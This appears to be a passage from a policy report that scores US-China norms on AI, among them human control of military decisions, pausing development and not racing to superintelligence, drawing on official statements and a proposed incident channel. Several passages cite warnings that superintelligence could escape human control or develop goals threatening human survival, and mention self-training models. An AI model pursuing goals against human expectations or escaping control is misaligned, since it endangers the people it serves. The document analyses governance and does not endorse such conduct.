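The norm against racing to superintelligence has many advocates, but few of them could try to build it themselves. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised a statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

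That statement specifies when the ban should end more clearly than the whaling moratorium did, but it doesn't say who would decide whether a consensus exists. The red-lines call set a deadline for an agreement, but the United States and China had not signed one by the end of November 2026.

Some of the newer calls come from people with more to give up. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control with superintelligence" a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He asked researchers to leave the "default path". According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang asked for neither. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide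 slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model voluntarily.

Amodei's essay also calls for less than its title suggests. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes his view that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Someone who believes this can support slowing down only as long as China doesn't get ahead. That condition is compatible with a norm, but if officials in Beijing feel the same way about an American lead, both sides can favour restraint indefinitely and neither will begin.

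The strongest warning in China came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. The same post describes Chinese companies talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, one of the leading companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the scientists in Beijing had wanted to forbid.

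Xi's sentence about human control could support a norm against racing if one accepted Wang's premise that people could not control superintelligence. If AI must always remain under human control, it would then follow that nobody should build superintelligence. Beijing has publicly accepted several times that AI must remain under human control, but it has not drawn that conclusion. For now, a coder should record Xi's words only as support for human control.

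### How Washington and Beijing reject it

Trump's statements on regulating AI have been inconsistent. In September he claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in November. VOA reports that at the regional summit in Shenzhen that week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", explaining that the problem with super intelligence was that it "may be too super".

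The rejection of "globalist regulation" is the hardest of these to code. A government can accept a norm but refuse to let an international body enforce it, as the United States did when it stayed out of the International Criminal Court without defending genocide. "Anything to control or stifle" goes further because it also covers a rule that two countries adopt by themselves. The phrase is better coded as a challenge to the validity of any norm that slows AI down, though the guardrails remark later that week makes this less certain.

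There is less doubt about another remark from the same press conference. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins," and "Remember that." When Bessent was asked how the United States could limit military AI and also win the race, he answered that the two issues were very different and that "we must stay ahead". He added that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". These statements dispute the validity of the norm against racing, because they treat the race as something a responsible government ought to win. They also show that, at least in Washington, support for human control does not imply support for slowing down, since Bessent presented the military understanding as separate from the race.

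Trump did tell Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. If investors are right about what superintelligence would be worth, almost any rule that kept a leading company from building it would do that. So this exception too would cover nearly every case the norm is meant for.

Beijing's position is less openly hostile. The Straits Times reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Financial Express reports that in September Xi described competition between the two economies as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

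The objection about catching up sounds like one about fairness, since the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped today, and a freeze therefore asks more of China. As worded, it disputes the norm's application, because China would still owe restraint later or under other terms. But it may in effect challenge the norm's validity, since whichever country is behind can always make the same objection, and a norm that exempts the country in second place can't restrain a race between two. The objection also concerns particular measures, above all American limits on chip sales, which China could oppose whatever it thought of superintelligence. The fairest code seems to be "application, pending evidence", where the evidence would be a Chinese proposal for terms that China would accept.

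Perceived unfairness can turn a challenger against the norm itself. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If Chinese officials come to see "AI safety" as another name for export controls, their objections could harden, as African governments' objections to the International Criminal Court did.

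### Liu Chong's case against a fixed threshold

Liu Chong comes closest to stating the terms a Chinese official might accept. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post published his argument at the end of September, and 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises it in Korean.

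Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. The two countries should instead build a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, rather than rely on an abstract red line. They would need a common vocabulary for this. They would have to agree on how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous, which behaviours count as a security incident, and when growing risk means developers should slow or stop training. They wouldn't need to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if their competition got worse.

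Liu disputes how to write the norm on red lines, but he takes for granted that there may come a time to slow down or stop. This is applicatory contestation, so a coder who listed him as an opponent of red lines would be only half right. He is closer to the pause norm than Trump has come, but he is an analyst, and his government has not adopted his proposal. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because their best models are closed, so the first burden would fall on the other side.

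Liu's objection to fixed thresholds is partly right. Precise norms do badly when circumstances change, as the submarine rule did, and a limit on chips or electricity would miss more and more as chips improved. But someone has to decide when to move a threshold. If American officials thought the risk had risen and Chinese officials thought it hadn't, Liu's system would give them a shared vocabulary for the argument, as the whaling commission had, but no way to settle it.

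One compromise could be to fix the procedure and let the numbers change, with set review dates and an agreed default if the parties can't agree. Amodei's checkpoints already work a little like this, since they depend on a model's capabilities rather than on its size. Amodei would have an evaluator inside the company judge what the model can do, while Liu thinks a few leading companies shouldn't decide the direction of AI governance and wants stronger supervision of them.

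### A dialogue without a duty

The two governments have also been building institutions. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that they agreed to launch new talks, while The Straits Times reports that they did not formalise the idea then. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed. He also disclosed that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

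The Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But on 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States called the talks a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and expected the next round by November, according to its fact sheet, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. China's list of eight outcomes from the visit also includes an AI dialogue. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen in November did not mention that a round had taken place.

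The channel counts for something on institutionalisation, but towards a norm of reporting accidents rather than one of restraint. At most, it would oblige each government to tell the other about an accident. The experts who spoke to VOA expected it to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake, and the two sides still had to agree on when to notify. A country could comply fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible, as long as it reported every accident.

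One precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons that might start a war. The agreement was useful, but it was not a norm against building warheads, and the Soviet arsenal roughly tripled over the next fifteen years.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA. China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to offer restraint. If he is right, the channel will not lead to anything stricter.

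The new vocabulary may even do some harm. The US government now calls all AI "super intelligence", so by that definition a ban on superintelligence would cover software that sorts parcels. Anyone who drafts a norm against racing will have to define the forbidden act without the word most campaigners use for it.

### The scores

The human-control norm has separate scores for nuclear decisions and other military decisions because the evidence for the two is so different. The last row is a description and has no score.

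| Measure | Human control of military and nuclear decisions | Pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Not racing to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Nuclear: 2, both governments named the same decision in 2024. Other military: 1, "any" decision and "major" actions are different rules | 1, each company judges its own safeguards | 1, some proposals name an act and a threshold, but the two governments share no definition |
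| Durability | Nuclear: 1, two years without a known test. Other military: 0, only just announced | 0, Anthropic dropped the clearest pledge after about two and a half years | 0, nothing yet that could endure |
| Concordance | Nuclear: 2, the United States, China, Britain and France, without Russia. Other military: 1, Bessent's account and a general sentence from Xi | 2, OpenAI and Anthropic accept it with conditions | 0, scientists and some politicians support it, but neither government that could make a bid does |
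| Institutionalisation | Nuclear: 1, national policies and no joint procedure. Other military: 1, American rules on human judgement and no joint text | 1, company rules, promised evaluators and Chinese guidance | 0, a dialogue and an incident channel with no duty to slow down |
| Conduct | Nuclear: 1, no known breach, but little temptation. Other military: no score, because outsiders can't see who decides | 1, real pauses, nearly all after accidents | 0, open competition |
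| Type of contestation | Application: what counts as involvement, and which actions are major | An exception for close races that works as a challenge to validity | Validity in Washington; mostly application in Beijing |

The 2 for concordance on pausing is the most debatable score. It is based on what OpenAI and Anthropic said and did after their accidents. A coder who gave more weight to Anthropic's February policy could fairly score it 1, because a policy of pausing only when far ahead is heavily conditional. The 1 for specificity on racing is also generous, since it is based on researchers' drafts that no government has taken up.

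Trump's "joint guardrails" have not changed any score. KJZZ reports that nobody has announced what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, so they could concern military decisions, incident reports or the race itself.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, after the period these scores cover. If they issued a joint text there repeating Bessent's words, concordance on military decisions would rise to 2. Specificity would stay at 1 until the two governments also agreed on which military actions are major.
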